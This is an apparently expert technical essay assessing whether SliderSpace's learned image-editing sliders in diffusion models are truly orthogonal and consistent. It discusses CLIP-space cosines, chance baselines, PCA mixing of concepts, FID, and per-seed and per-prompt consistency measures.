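These should be finished images rather than the predictions used in training, since people see the finished images. The matrix could also depend on when the slider is active. Gandikota and colleagues found that applying a slider at every timestep strongly changes the picture's structure, while applying it only after the first few steps keeps the structure and makes a subtler edit.

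Averaging can hide how much a slider's effect varies between images. Suppose the effect on each image has a cosine of only 0.5 with the slider's target, and the rest of the effect points in unrelated directions from image to image. Over 100 images the unrelated parts mostly cancel, and the average effect has a cosine of about 0.985 with the target. The matrix of averages could then look almost perfect even though every edit was 60 degrees off. With a second matrix, which takes the cosine on each image before averaging, we would see whether the edits to individual images overlap. We would still need to check each slider's consistency separately.

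Neither the paper nor the appendix to its preprint reports the cosines between the trained sliders' effects, or between each slider's effect and its own target. Measuring them would not take much compute. Forty sliders and 200 new seeds would require 8,000 edited images and 200 originals, compared with the 5,000 images the search generates at the start.

### How small a cosine chance alone produces

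Low cosines in such a matrix would not prove much by themselves, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $m$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square is $1/m$ on average. The cosine has a mean of zero by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{m}$.

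*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives this baseline for text embeddings and treats anything within three standard deviations as compatible with chance. For a widely used version of CLIP, which outputs 768 numbers, the standard deviation is about 0.036, so three standard deviations are about 0.11. With 32 sliders there are 496 pairs, and if all the effects were random, only one or two cosines would be expected to fall outside this range. Broken sliders that changed images at random would therefore pass a test that only required cosines below 0.2.

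However, this calculation assumes that the vectors spread equally in all 768 dimensions, and image edits probably don't. If most edits to a portrait move its embedding within a small part of CLIP's space, two unrelated edits will overlap more often.

The effective dimension measures how many dimensions the vectors really use. One common definition, the participation ratio, is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

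where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. If 20 of them are equal and the rest are zero, $D$ is 20. If ten are equal to 10 and the other 758 are equal to 0.05, $D$ is about 19, even though the vectors vary at least slightly in all 768 dimensions.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that connects this to cosines. For two vectors $x$ and $y$ drawn independently from the same distribution,

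$$D = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(x \cdot y)^2}$$

If the vectors all have about the same length, the right-hand side is one divided by the average squared cosine. Typical cosines between unrelated vectors are therefore about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.22 when $D$ is 20.

The same result can be better or worse than chance depending on the baseline. Suppose the typical cosine between 32 trained sliders is 0.05. This is slightly worse than chance if unrelated edits spread over all 768 dimensions. But if those edits have an effective dimension of 20, it is less than a quarter of the cosine expected by chance, and the search has clearly separated the sliders.

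The size of the embedding doesn't determine the effective dimension $D$, which may differ between prompts. In their preprint's appendix, Gandikota and colleagues report that the 50th component for "person" has about as much variance as the 20th for "waterfalls". This shows that images of people vary more, but it doesn't give $D$ for either prompt, because multiplying every variance by the same factor leaves $D$ unchanged. $D$ may also differ between images and edits.

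The number also depends on how it is defined. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which studies how varied language models' answers are, compares the participation ratio with effective rank, a similar measure based on entropy. Effective rank is more sensitive to small variances, so the two can differ when many of these add up. The paper subtracts the mean embedding before computing either measure, since the mean otherwise dominates. Subtracting the mean from effect vectors would be a mistake when testing for overlap, because it would remove any side effect that all the sliders share.

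A simpler baseline, which avoids the choice of definition, is to compute the same matrix for a set of random adapters scaled to change images about as much as the trained sliders do. The trained sliders should have clearly lower cosines than the random adapters.

### What diversity and FID measure

Gandikota and colleagues measured how much variety the sliders add. For each of six prompts, including "monster", "dog" and "Van Gogh", they generated 2,500 images, each with three sliders chosen at random from a set of 32. They compared the images using DreamSim, a learned measure of perceptual similarity. The images varied more than those from the model without sliders and matched the prompt about equally well. On their project page, they put the gain in diversity at 40 per cent. People in a user study also tended to judge the slider images more diverse.

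Their other main measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares two collections of images. A trained network converts each image into a list of features, and the features of each collection are summarised by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. FID is

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With only one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations, so a collection with the right mean but too little variety gets a worse (higher) score.

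For art styles, the reference collection came from enthusiasts' hand-compiled list of 4,388 artists whose styles the model SDXL can imitate. Gandikota and colleagues trained 64 sliders on the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and again switched on three at random for each image. For comparison, they trained 64 Concept Sliders on styles described by a language model. They also tried prompting directly, with either style names from language models or the generic phrase about a famous artist.

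| Source of the images | FID against the artist collection (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SliderSpace, 64 sliders | 19.12 |
| Concept Sliders, 64 sliders | 32.86 |
| Style names from language models | 38.84 |
| Generic prompt | 76.08 |

A further test used COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and 64 general-purpose sliders trained for SDXL-DMD. This fast version of SDXL generates images in four steps, but the images are less varied. The sliders improved SDXL-DMD's FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to SDXL's 11.72.

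These are good results for coverage, since the sliders bring the model's output closer to the range of a reference collection. They cannot establish orthogonality, because DreamSim diversity and FID are both computed on the pooled images, without regard to which slider made each one.

Suppose a set contains a perfect age slider and a perfect glasses slider, and we replace them with two scrambled sliders. On half of the noise seeds, the first scrambled slider ages the person and the second adds glasses; on the other half, they swap roles. Choosing sliders at random still produces the same images with the same frequencies, so the expected diversity and FID don't change. But if ageing has a similar effect from one face to the next, and so does adding glasses, the two scrambled sliders have nearly the same average effect vector, with a cosine close to 1.

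Duplicate sliders could also go unnoticed. If the 32 sliders were really 16 sliders, each present twice, a random choice of three would include a duplicate pair less than 10 per cent of the time, so more than 90 per cent of the images would still combine three different edits.

The effect of adding sliders gives some indirect evidence against heavy duplication. In the art-style test, Gandikota and colleagues matched the FID of 64 Concept Sliders with 10 SliderSpace directions, and the score kept improving up to about 40. Adding directions 11 to 40 should have made little difference if they merely repeated the first ten, so at least some of them contribute something new, though they could still overlap substantially with earlier ones. The gains after 40 were small, which might mean that the sliders beyond that point are redundant, or that they add real but rare variations that hardly affect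 FID.

### What the ablations isolate

In the preprint's appendix, Gandikota and colleagues report several ablations for the art-style task, each removing part of the method to see whether the result gets worse. In one, they trained multiple sliders on the same concept with an ordinary loss for customising image models, without assigning each slider a component to follow. Many of the resulting directions were redundant or useless.

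This is reasonable evidence that separate targets help, but not that they need to be perpendicular, because the ablation removes the separate targets, the right angles and the comparison in CLIP space together. A more precise test would keep the loss and change only the targets, for example by rotating the 40 components among themselves. The rotated targets would still be perpendicular, but each would mix several of the original components. If sliders trained on them were equally easy to interpret, PCA's particular choice of axes would not matter much. Neither the paper nor the preprint's appendix includes this comparison, or one with targets that are distinct but not perpendicular.

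Another ablation keeps the PCA but applies it to the predicted images instead of their CLIP embeddings. The sliders then mostly control colour, texture and shape, and Gandikota and colleagues found fewer changes of meaning. The targets are exactly perpendicular in both cases, so the improvement with CLIP must come from its embedding space.

With a fixed amount of training, LoRA adapters of rank one gave better FID than higher-rank ones. Here too, it would be useful to know the cosines with the targets. A higher-rank adapter can represent more changes to the model and might get closer to its component, but it may need more training to do so.

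Finally, they replaced CLIP with other encoders. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, gave similar diversity and agreement with the prompt, though each encoder did better on some concepts. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, produced sliders that made finer distinctions between people, including ones labelled "glasses", "wrinkled" and "cheek bone". PCA supplies perpendicular targets in each encoder's space, but two edits whose effects are perpendicular in CLIP's space may not be perpendicular in DINOv2's.

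## Whether a right angle in CLIP space means a separate concept

Suppose training went perfectly and the effects of all 40 sliders are at right angles in CLIP's embedding space. This shows that the sliders control 40 separate concepts only if CLIP places separate concepts at right angles and mixtures of concepts at other angles. Angles in this space must also reflect meaning rather than an arbitrary choice of scale, and CLIP's embedding must change whenever something people care about changes in the image.

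The rotated age and glasses directions are perpendicular even though each changes both attributes, so a right angle does not rule out a mixture of concepts. Directions for separate concepts can also meet at other angles.

### Separate concepts that are not perpendicular

Let $g$ be the unit vector along which CLIP's embedding of a portrait moves when the person puts on glasses, and $a$ the unit vector along which it moves when the person gets older. Suppose their cosine is 0.4, perhaps because captions that mention glasses often mention grandparents. Suppose also that glasses and age vary independently in the generated portraits, each with a variance of 1. The embedding of a portrait is then

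$$z = \bar z + s\,g + t\,a$$

where $s$ and $t$ are independent random numbers with a mean of zero. The covariance matrix is $\Sigma = gg^{\top} + aa^{\top}$, and multiplying it by $g + a$ gives

$$\Sigma(g + a) = (1 + 0.4)\,g + (0.4 + 1)\,a = 1.4\,(g + a)$$

The same calculation for $g - a$ gives a factor of 0.6. PCA therefore returns $g + a$ and $g - a$, with variances of 1.4 and 0.6. They are perpendicular, because $(g + a)\cdot(g - a) = 1 - 1 = 0$. Sliders trained towards these directions would both add glasses, but the $g + a$ slider would also make the face older, while the $g - a$ slider would make it younger.

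Meanwhile, a clean glasses slider and a clean age slider, with effects $g$ and $a$, would fail the orthogonality test with a cosine of 0.4, so the test gives the wrong result for both pairs. Using more images doesn't help, because it only brings PCA closer to the two mixtures.

PCA does better when one concept varies more than the other. If glasses have a variance of 4 and age a variance of 1, the components are proportional to $g + 0.13a$ and $a - 0.5g$. The glasses slider now adds only 0.13 units of age for every unit of glasses, but the age slider still removes half a unit of glasses for every unit of age. A method that requires right angles cannot return both $g$ and $a$, because they are 66 degrees apart.

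There is some evidence that distinct concepts overlap in CLIP. Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, studied CLIP's text embeddings of 49,815 English words. Eggplants and tomatoes are different vegetables, so their embeddings may well share a component. Jiang and colleagues call two vectors partially orthogonal, given a third, if subtracting their projections onto the third makes them perpendicular. For example, if "eggplant" were (1, 1, 0), "tomato" (1, 0, 1) and "vegetable" (1, 0, 0), the cosine between eggplant and tomato would be 0.5, but it would drop to zero after subtracting the vegetable component. To look for shared components in CLIP, they took nine categories of ten words each and removed the direction of each category's name in turn from the word embeddings. The cosines between words in that category generally fell more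 than those within the other categories.

These were words rather than edits to images, and an effect vector subtracts the original image, which removes much of what two pictures share. But adding a beard and making someone bald both make a face look more typically male, and that alone might give their effect vectors a positive cosine in CLIP space.

### Removing the overlap by projection

One remedy for overlapping directions is to make them perpendicular. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, but in h-space rather than CLIP space. H-space consists of the activations at the narrowest point of the denoiser across all timesteps. To find a direction, they generated portraits, scored them with an attribute classifier, and subtracted the average activations of the lowest-scoring portraits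 from those of the highest-scoring ones.

The resulting age direction also changed apparent gender, and the glasses direction also changed age. Haas and colleagues suggest that such side effects can come from correlations in the training data. To remove the effect of $v_2$ from $v_1$, they subtract the projection:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\|v_2\|^2}\, v_2$$

They then edited 100 random portraits, repeated this with ten different seeds, and used CLIP to score the change in five attributes. This is close to a response matrix, except that the scores are not in units of each attribute's natural range. The rows for two of the edits were:

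| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, after projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Age, original | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Age, after projection | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The original glasses edit changed the scores for age and gender about twice as much as the score for glasses. Projection removed most of these unintended changes. Only two of the five edits had their largest effect on the intended attribute before projection, but all five did afterwards.

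But the new glasses edit changed the hat score almost as much as the glasses score, and the new age edit still changed the glasses score by 0.38. Some of this may come from the measurement. CLIP scored glasses by comparing each image with "A person wearing glasses" and "A person", and an older face might match the first phrase better even without glasses. Still, projection in h-space didn't guarantee separate effects in the image.

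The effect of subtracting the projection also depends on why the directions overlap. Suppose the true directions for glasses and age are perpendicular, but the glasses wearers in the sample are older on average. The difference between the averages might then be $g + 0.5a$, which has a cosine of 0.45 with $a$. Subtracting the projection leaves $g$, which adds glasses without changing age. In the CLIP example, by contrast, the original direction $g$ already did this, even though it had a cosine of 0.4 with $a$. Subtracting the projection there gives $g - 0.4a$, which adds glasses and makes the face younger. Because the cosines are nearly the same in the two cases, one needs to look at the images to know whether projection removes a side effect or creates one.

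Haas and colleagues also ran PCA in h-space. For faces, they found components for pose, smile, gender and age, but the components were harder to interpret for models trained on churches and bedrooms. PCA's axes are perpendicular for all these models, so the right angles can't explain why the face components were meaningful.

### How scaling can change the angle

For some models, the cosine between two embeddings depends on a scale that training does not determine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for linear models of the kind used in recommender systems. Such a model gives every user and every film a vector, and uses the dot product of the two vectors to predict how much the user will like the film.

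If a user is at (3, 1) and two films are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the user's dot products with the films are 4 and 2, and the cosine between the films is zero. Doubling the first coordinate of every film and halving the first coordinate of every user moves the user to (1.5, 1) and the films to (2, 1) and (2, −1). The dot products are still 4 and 2, so the predictions are the same, but the cosine between the films is now 0.6.

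Whether this freedom exists depends on how training penalises large values. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and film matrices, rescaling leaves it unchanged, so the cosines are arbitrary. A separate penalty on each matrix fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of meaning. When the penalty is on the product and the model has as many dimensions as items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero, even if some of the items are nearly identical.

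They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, this time with only 50 dimensions. Three permitted scalings of the same model gave very different patterns of similarity between the items.

Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but their proofs cover only linear models. One remedy they propose is to train on cosines directly, which is what CLIP does. Doubling one coordinate of the image embeddings and halving it in the text embeddings would change their lengths, and therefore the cosines CLIP is trained on, so CLIP's training does not leave this particular rescaling arbitrary.

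CLIP's training only compares images with texts. If an edit moves an image's embedding by $\Delta$, the dot product $\Delta \cdot t$ measures how far the edit moves the image towards a text $t$, and training gives this number a meaning. *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. It subtracts CLIP's embedding of "not young" from its embedding of "young" and compares the result with photographs of faces. The average cosine fell from 0.037 for babies to −0.027 for elderly people, with children and adults in between. The orthogonality test instead uses $\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2$, which compares one change in an image with another, and CLIP's training never makes that comparison.

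Suppose the third coordinate is zero in every caption's embedding, and two edits move an image's embedding by (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The cosine between the edits is 0.5, but the parts that captions can describe, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. Training affects the third coordinate only through the length of the image embedding, so the edits' overlap in that coordinate may have little to do with meaning. How much real edits move CLIP's embedding in directions that captions don't use would have to be measured.

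### Choosing a different inner product

Whether two vectors are perpendicular also depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying them. The ordinary dot product adds up the products of matching coordinates. Any symmetric, positive-definite matrix $M$ gives another valid rule:

$$\langle x, y \rangle_M = x^{\top} M\, y$$

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) address this problem for language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model's predictions depend on dot products between its internal state and a vector for each word, so one can transform the word vectors and make a compensating change to the internal states without changing any prediction. Park and colleagues choose an inner product meant to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely of each other, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers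 to a man or a woman. They call this the causal inner product and estimate it by setting $M$ to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

The same idea solves half of the problem with $g$ and $a$. If $M$ is the inverse of the covariance $\Sigma$ within the plane of the two concepts, then $g$ and $a$ both have length 1 and are perpendicular, so the clean sliders now pass. But $g + a$ and $g - a$ are also perpendicular, so the mixed sliders pass too. PCA can't distinguish the two pairs either, because the variance is now equal in every direction in the plane.

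This also relies on age and glasses being uncorrelated in the portraits. If their correlation is 0.3, the cosine between $g$ and $a$ under the new inner product is −0.3, because the covariance then depends on who wears glasses as well as on how CLIP represents glasses.

### Angles created by subtracting an average

Even with a fixed inner product, subtracting an average before computing the cosine can determine the result. Lu and colleagues derive an example from an earlier measure called Heterogeneous CLIPScore. This measure scores images for each attribute on a list, after subtracting the average embedding of the attributes on the list. If the list contains just two attributes, with embeddings $p$ and $q$, the subtraction gives

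$$p - \frac{p+q}{2} = \frac{p-q}{2}, \qquad q - \frac{p+q}{2} = -\frac{p-q}{2}$$

The two vectors are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, whatever the attributes mean, so even near-synonyms such as "spectacles" and "eyeglasses" would become opposites. Longer lists are also affected. When Lu and colleagues removed "long hair" from a list of six attributes, the score for "short hair" fell almost to zero, and removing "elder" nearly doubled the score for "young".

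The same arithmetic could make duplicate sliders look orthogonal. If 32 effect vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.8 between every pair, subtracting their average changes every cosine to −1/31, or about −0.03. Starting cosines of 0.5 or 0.95 would give the same result. A researcher who centred the effects would report almost perfect right angles for 32 sliders that do nearly the same thing.

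### Changes that CLIP may not register

An orthogonality test can only detect changes that move the encoder's embedding. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that some important changes can't move it, because CLIP represents each image as a single unit vector and compares vectors by their cosine. They say an ideal embedding should represent four things: what is in the image, which attribute belongs to which object, where the objects are, and negation in a caption. Their central claim is that an embedding that represents image content correctly can't also meet the requirements for any of the others.

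Their proof for attributes can be followed with a picture of a red car and a black ball. The embedding of the picture should be close to those of "car" and "ball" and far from those of all other objects. Assuming that the embeddings of all objects add up to roughly zero, the best position is the sum of the two, scaled to unit length. Next, a red car must stay closer to other cars than to a ball, so its embedding is that of a car plus a small shift, which Kang and colleagues take to be towards the word "red". Cars and balls are about equally associated with red, so the shift is the same for both, and likewise for black. If $\delta$ is a small number and $p$ and $q$ are the sizes of the two shifts, the embedding of the picture is proportional to

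$$(1-\delta)(\text{car} + \text{ball}) + p\,\text{red} + q\,\text{black}$$

This expression is the same for a black car and a red ball as for a red car and a black ball, so a slider that swapped the two colours would have an effect vector of zero. PCA on such embeddings would never find that slider. The test would also miss a colour swap that was a side effect of another slider.

The proof seems to me weaker than the claim. For image content, Kang and colleagues require only that a picture be closer to the text for an object it contains than to the text for one it doesn't. Many positions satisfy this, but the proof uses only the best one. An embedding slightly away from that position could still record which object is red. That would meet their requirement for attributes, which is only that pictures differing in which object is red have different embeddings. They show that their result holds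 when the colour shift is randomly disturbed, but a trained network could disturb it systematically.

Their measurements suggest that CLIP handles this poorly in practice. On CLEVR-bind, a test of matching attributes to objects, one version of CLIP chose the right caption 20.2 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, it scored 30.5 per cent, when guessing would also give 25 per cent. It did better on a test involving natural colours, scoring 63.1 per cent when guessing would give 50 per cent. These tests all compare images with captions, so an image embedding could contain the right information in a form that the captions don't match. Comparing effect vectors for colour swaps would be a more direct test.

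A single embedding also loses some detail about small parts of the image. CLIP computes an embedding for each patch of the image but normally discards these. Lu and colleagues kept them and measured, in standard deviations, how well the resulting scores separated photographs with and without each attribute. Adding the patch embeddings raised the average separation from 1.62 to 2.03 for five localised attributes, including eyeglasses, but only from 1.11 to 1.13 for eleven global attributes, including gender. An edit that affects only someone's glasses may therefore have a less reliable effect vector than one that affects the whole face.

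### Attributes that people associate

People may also group attributes differently from CLIP. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, used 1,000 nouns that people had rated from 1 to 5 on 229 questions, such as "is it dangerous?" They gave each noun to the image generator Stable Diffusion as a prompt. Then they trained linear probes, which are simple regression models, to predict the ratings from the numbers inside CLIP's text encoder and at two places in the denoiser.

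Two attributes counted as entangled for people if the two sets of ratings across nouns were more similar, or more opposed, than chance would explain. The same rule applied to the probes' weights.

| Where the probes read | Entangled for people only | Entangled for probes only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder | 31.5% | 3.7% | 64.8% |
| Narrowest point of the denoiser | 19.0% | 10.1% | 70.9% |
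| Output of the denoiser | 4.0% | 20.2% | 75.8% |

Nearly a third of the attribute pairs were entangled in the ratings but not in the CLIP probes. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP can separate attributes that people closely associate. If so, people might still see two perpendicular directions in CLIP as versions of the same concept.

I would not put much weight on the size of this gap. Correlated ratings don't mean that people confuse two attributes. Large objects tend to be heavy, but people can still tell size from weight. The comparison between parts of the network is also uneven, because chance cosines are larger in fewer dimensions. Braunstein and colleagues reduced CLIP's output to about 120 dimensions, where a pair needed a cosine above roughly 0.15 to count as entangled. For the denoiser's output, they considered 1,550 to 1,950 dimensions, where about 0.04 would be enough.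 This difference alone would make CLIP appear to separate more pairs. These probes also used the text encoder with single-word prompts, whereas effect vectors come from the image encoder.

CLIP may represent density badly. The study's probes couldn't reliably predict the answers to "is it dense?", and Braunstein and colleagues suggest that captions seldom mention density. Attributes related to shape, size, colour and material were also harder to predict, on average, than more abstract ones. CLIP's training texts may also have rarely described details such as the curve of a chair's legs, which an artist might want to control with a slider.

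### The case for orthogonality

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) nevertheless give a good theoretical reason to expect separate concepts to be roughly perpendicular in a capable encoder. They ask what an encoder's embeddings must look like for simple classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all combinations. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise cats from photographs taken mostly indoors should also recognise a cat on the moon.

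They set three requirements. First, every combination of concept values must have its own region in the embedding space. Second, a classifier trained on any permitted subset of combinations must be correct on all combinations. Third, classifiers trained on different permitted subsets must assign the same probabilities to every image. Their proof covers concepts with two values each and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. It shows that, under these requirements, every embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and that the change in embedding from switching one concept's value must be perpendicular to the change from switching another's.

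To see why, let $d$ be the change in the embedding when a dog replaces a cat, and $o$ the change when the scene moves outdoors. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Under the three requirements, this makes the weights $w$ of the dog classifier proportional to $d$. Moving the scene outdoors changes the classifier's score by $w \cdot o$, which has to be zero, since otherwise the classifier would score the same animal differently in different places. Because $w$ is proportional to $d$, it follows that $d \cdot o = 0$.

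Conversely, if embeddings in this setting are sums of perpendicular parts, classifiers will generalise to new combinations. But the theorem requires classifiers trained on different subsets to agree exactly, a very strict condition that Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. It also requires particular kinds of training subset, such as every subset of a fixed size just over half of all combinations.

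The embeddings of real encoders only partly fit this pattern of perpendicular parts that add up. Uselis and colleagues tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three sets of images with known factors. The average cosine between changes for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an encoder with random weights. Sums of one vector per concept explained only 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, and 12 to 42 per cent for the random encoder. Encoders whose embeddings fitted these sums better were also more accurate on new combinations of concepts.

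An average cosine of 0.1 is much better for SliderSpace than the 0.4 in the example of glasses and age. However, it isn't always enough for PCA to find the right axes:

| Cosine between $g$ and $a$ | PCA components when variances are equal | PCA components when glasses have four times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $g + a$ and $g - a$ | $g + 0.13a$ and $a - 0.50g$ |
| 0.1 | $g + a$ and $g - a$ | $g + 0.03a$ and $a - 0.13g$ |
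| 0 | any perpendicular pair | $g$ and $a$ |

When two concept directions have a cosine of 0.1 and very different variances, each component is close to one of the concepts. If the variances are equal, the components are as badly mixed as before, because even a slight overlap makes the sum and difference of the two directions the directions of greatest and least variance. PCA recovers both concepts exactly only if they are perpendicular, uncorrelated in the generated images and different in variance. The first few components for a prompt may well differ in variance, but components 30 and 31 probably have similar variances and are more likely to be mixtures.

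The theorem therefore supports the assumption that separate concepts are at least approximately perpendicular, but not the inference that perpendicular directions represent separate concepts. In a perfect encoder, $g + a$ and $g - a$ are also perpendicular, but a slider trained on either would change both glasses and age.

### Two vintage sliders

Gandikota and colleagues' SliderSpace figure for the prompt "car" includes sliders labelled "British Vintage" and "Teal Tinted Vintage". Their targets are perpendicular in CLIP space, but both labels contain the word "vintage", so the sliders may not represent separate concepts.

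Two trained effects can be exactly perpendicular and still share a concept. Suppose the coordinates are the age of the car's design, how British it looks and how teal the picture is. The effects (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1) have a dot product of zero. Both make the car older, but the first also makes it more British and the second makes it less British and more teal, so neither slider changes only the car's age.

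Alternatively, the effects may still be less than a right angle apart after training, so that the two sliders overlap. Or the sliders may be distinct and the labels misleading. A language model wrote the labels, and it might have used "vintage" because the cars in the pictures were already old, or because a teal tint resembles a faded photograph. Since the labels alone can't settle this, the way to find out is to ask people to estimate the decade of each car with and without each slider.

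## Whether one direction does the same thing across seeds and prompts

A slider that ages one face and puts a hat on the next is of little use, even if its average effect is orthogonal to every other slider's. Gandikota and colleagues therefore separately require each SliderSpace direction to cause the same transformation "across both random seeds and prompt variations". They do not quantify this consistency, but it can be measured with the effect vectors used to test orthogonality.

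### Measuring agreement

Take one slider at a fixed strength, and choose some noise seeds and some prompts. For each seed $s$ and prompt $p$, compute the effect vector and divide it by its length to get a unit vector $u_{sp}$. Consistency is the mean cosine over all pairs of different images:

$$C = \operatorname{mean}\bigl(u_{sp} \cdot u_{s'p'}\bigr), \qquad (s,p) \neq (s',p')$$

A value of 1 means that the slider moves every image in exactly the same direction, and a value near 0 means that its effect on one image says nothing about its effect on the next. A hundred images form 4,950 pairs, but there is a shortcut. If $\bar u$ is the average of the $N$ unit vectors, then

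$$C = \frac{N\,\|\bar u\|^2 - 1}{N - 1}$$

The two images used to compute each effect vector have to start from the same noise. Otherwise, the vector would mostly measure how one seed's image differs from another's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the equivalent point about text. Shuffling the pairs leaves the average difference unchanged, but it changes the individual differences and therefore how well they agree.

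That study uses a slightly different measure, the mean cosine between each individual difference and the average difference. When all the differences have the same length, this is about $\sqrt{C}$, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.25. Anyone comparing published figures therefore has to check which measure each one uses.

A slider could also be consistent at half strength and erratic at full strength. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, edit images by adding a vector to the prompt's embedding. A small multiple of the vector changes almost nothing, while a large one starts to change other attributes, so they search automatically for a usable range. *FreeSliders* (2025) proposes three measures that take strength into account: how far a slider moves the image towards a named concept, how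 evenly it does so, and how much of the original it preserves. These measures describe a slider's effect on a given image and don't compare its effects across images.

### Separating seeds from prompts

$C$ depends on how many seeds and prompts the grid has. Suppose a slider has the same effect for every seed, but its effects for any two different prompts are at right angles to each other. With 100 seeds and two prompts, almost half of all pairs share a prompt, and $C$ is 0.50. With 100 seeds and 20 prompts, $C$ falls to 0.05 for the same slider.

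Sorting the pairs into three groups solves this. Let $C_p$ be the mean cosine for images with the same prompt but different seeds, $C_s$ for images with the same seed but different prompts, and $C_0$ for images that differ in both. The variation then divides into four parts that add up to 1:

$$\underbrace{C_0}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{(C_p - C_0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{(C_s - C_0)}_{\text{seed}} + \underbrace{(1 - C_p - C_s + C_0)}_{\text{interaction}} = 1$$

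The interaction is whatever depends on the particular combination of seed and prompt. Three invented sliders illustrate the difference:

| What decides the slider's effect | $C_p$ | $C_s$ | $C_0$ | Shared | Prompt | Seed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone, with perpendicular effects for different prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The seed alone, which picks one of two perpendicular effects | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
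| A coin toss between the same two effects for every image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first slider works perfectly as long as the user keeps the same prompt. The second works as expected on half of the seeds, and a seed that works with one prompt also works with others. With the third, the user can't predict whether it will work for any new combination of seed and prompt.

A seed can have its own effect on an image, even though the same noise becomes a dog under one prompt and a car under another. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the starting noise strongly influences colours and poses whatever the prompt. If a seed tends to produce close-ups, a slider for shoes will have nothing to act on under that seed, whether the prompt asks for a nurse or a farmer.

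A single picture can't show whether a change comes from the prompt, the seed, or the combination of the two. *CompSlider* (2025) compares its own method with an age slider made by Concept Sliders. In one example, with the prompt "A close-up of a man on the street", the Concept Sliders slider adds a hat to the man as its value increases. Finding the cause of the hat would require testing the slider on a grid of prompts and seeds.

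### What an average hides

Suppose a slider ages the face on 80 of 100 seeds. On the other 20 it does something else, always the same thing, with an effect at right angles to the first. Of the 9,900 ordered pairs, $80 \times 79 + 20 \times 19 = 6{,}700$ have a cosine of 1 and the rest have a cosine of 0, so

$$C = \frac{6{,}700}{9{,}900} \approx 0.68$$

A second slider might also score 0.68 because every pair of its effects has a cosine of 0.68. Each of its edits then lies about 34 degrees from the average edit. These edits are imprecise, but none is a completely different edit, whereas the first slider fails one time in five. Reporting the median instead would hide those failures completely, because more than two-thirds of the first slider's pairs agree perfectly, which makes its median cosine 1.

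The distribution of cosines distinguishes the two sliders. Each cosine compares a slider's effect on one image with its average effect on all the others. For the first slider, the cosine is 0.97 for 80 images and 0.23 for the other 20. For the second, it is close to 0.82 for every image.

A failure rate is easier to use than a histogram, but it needs a threshold and a large enough sample. One reasonable choice of threshold is to count an edit as a failure if it resembles the slider's usual effect no more closely than the other sliders' edits typically do. With 20 failures in 100 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 13 and 29 per cent, and even a slider with no failures in 100 could have a true rate of 3 per cent.

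Cosines also don't reveal when a slider barely changes an image. The effect vector is then very short and its direction mostly accidental, so the lengths belong in the report as well. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* shows this failure in a related task, merging two concepts, such as a lion and a cat, into one picture. Over ten seeds for each pair of concepts, one method gave subtle but stable blends, while another sometimes produced no visible blend and, rarely, a very attractive one.

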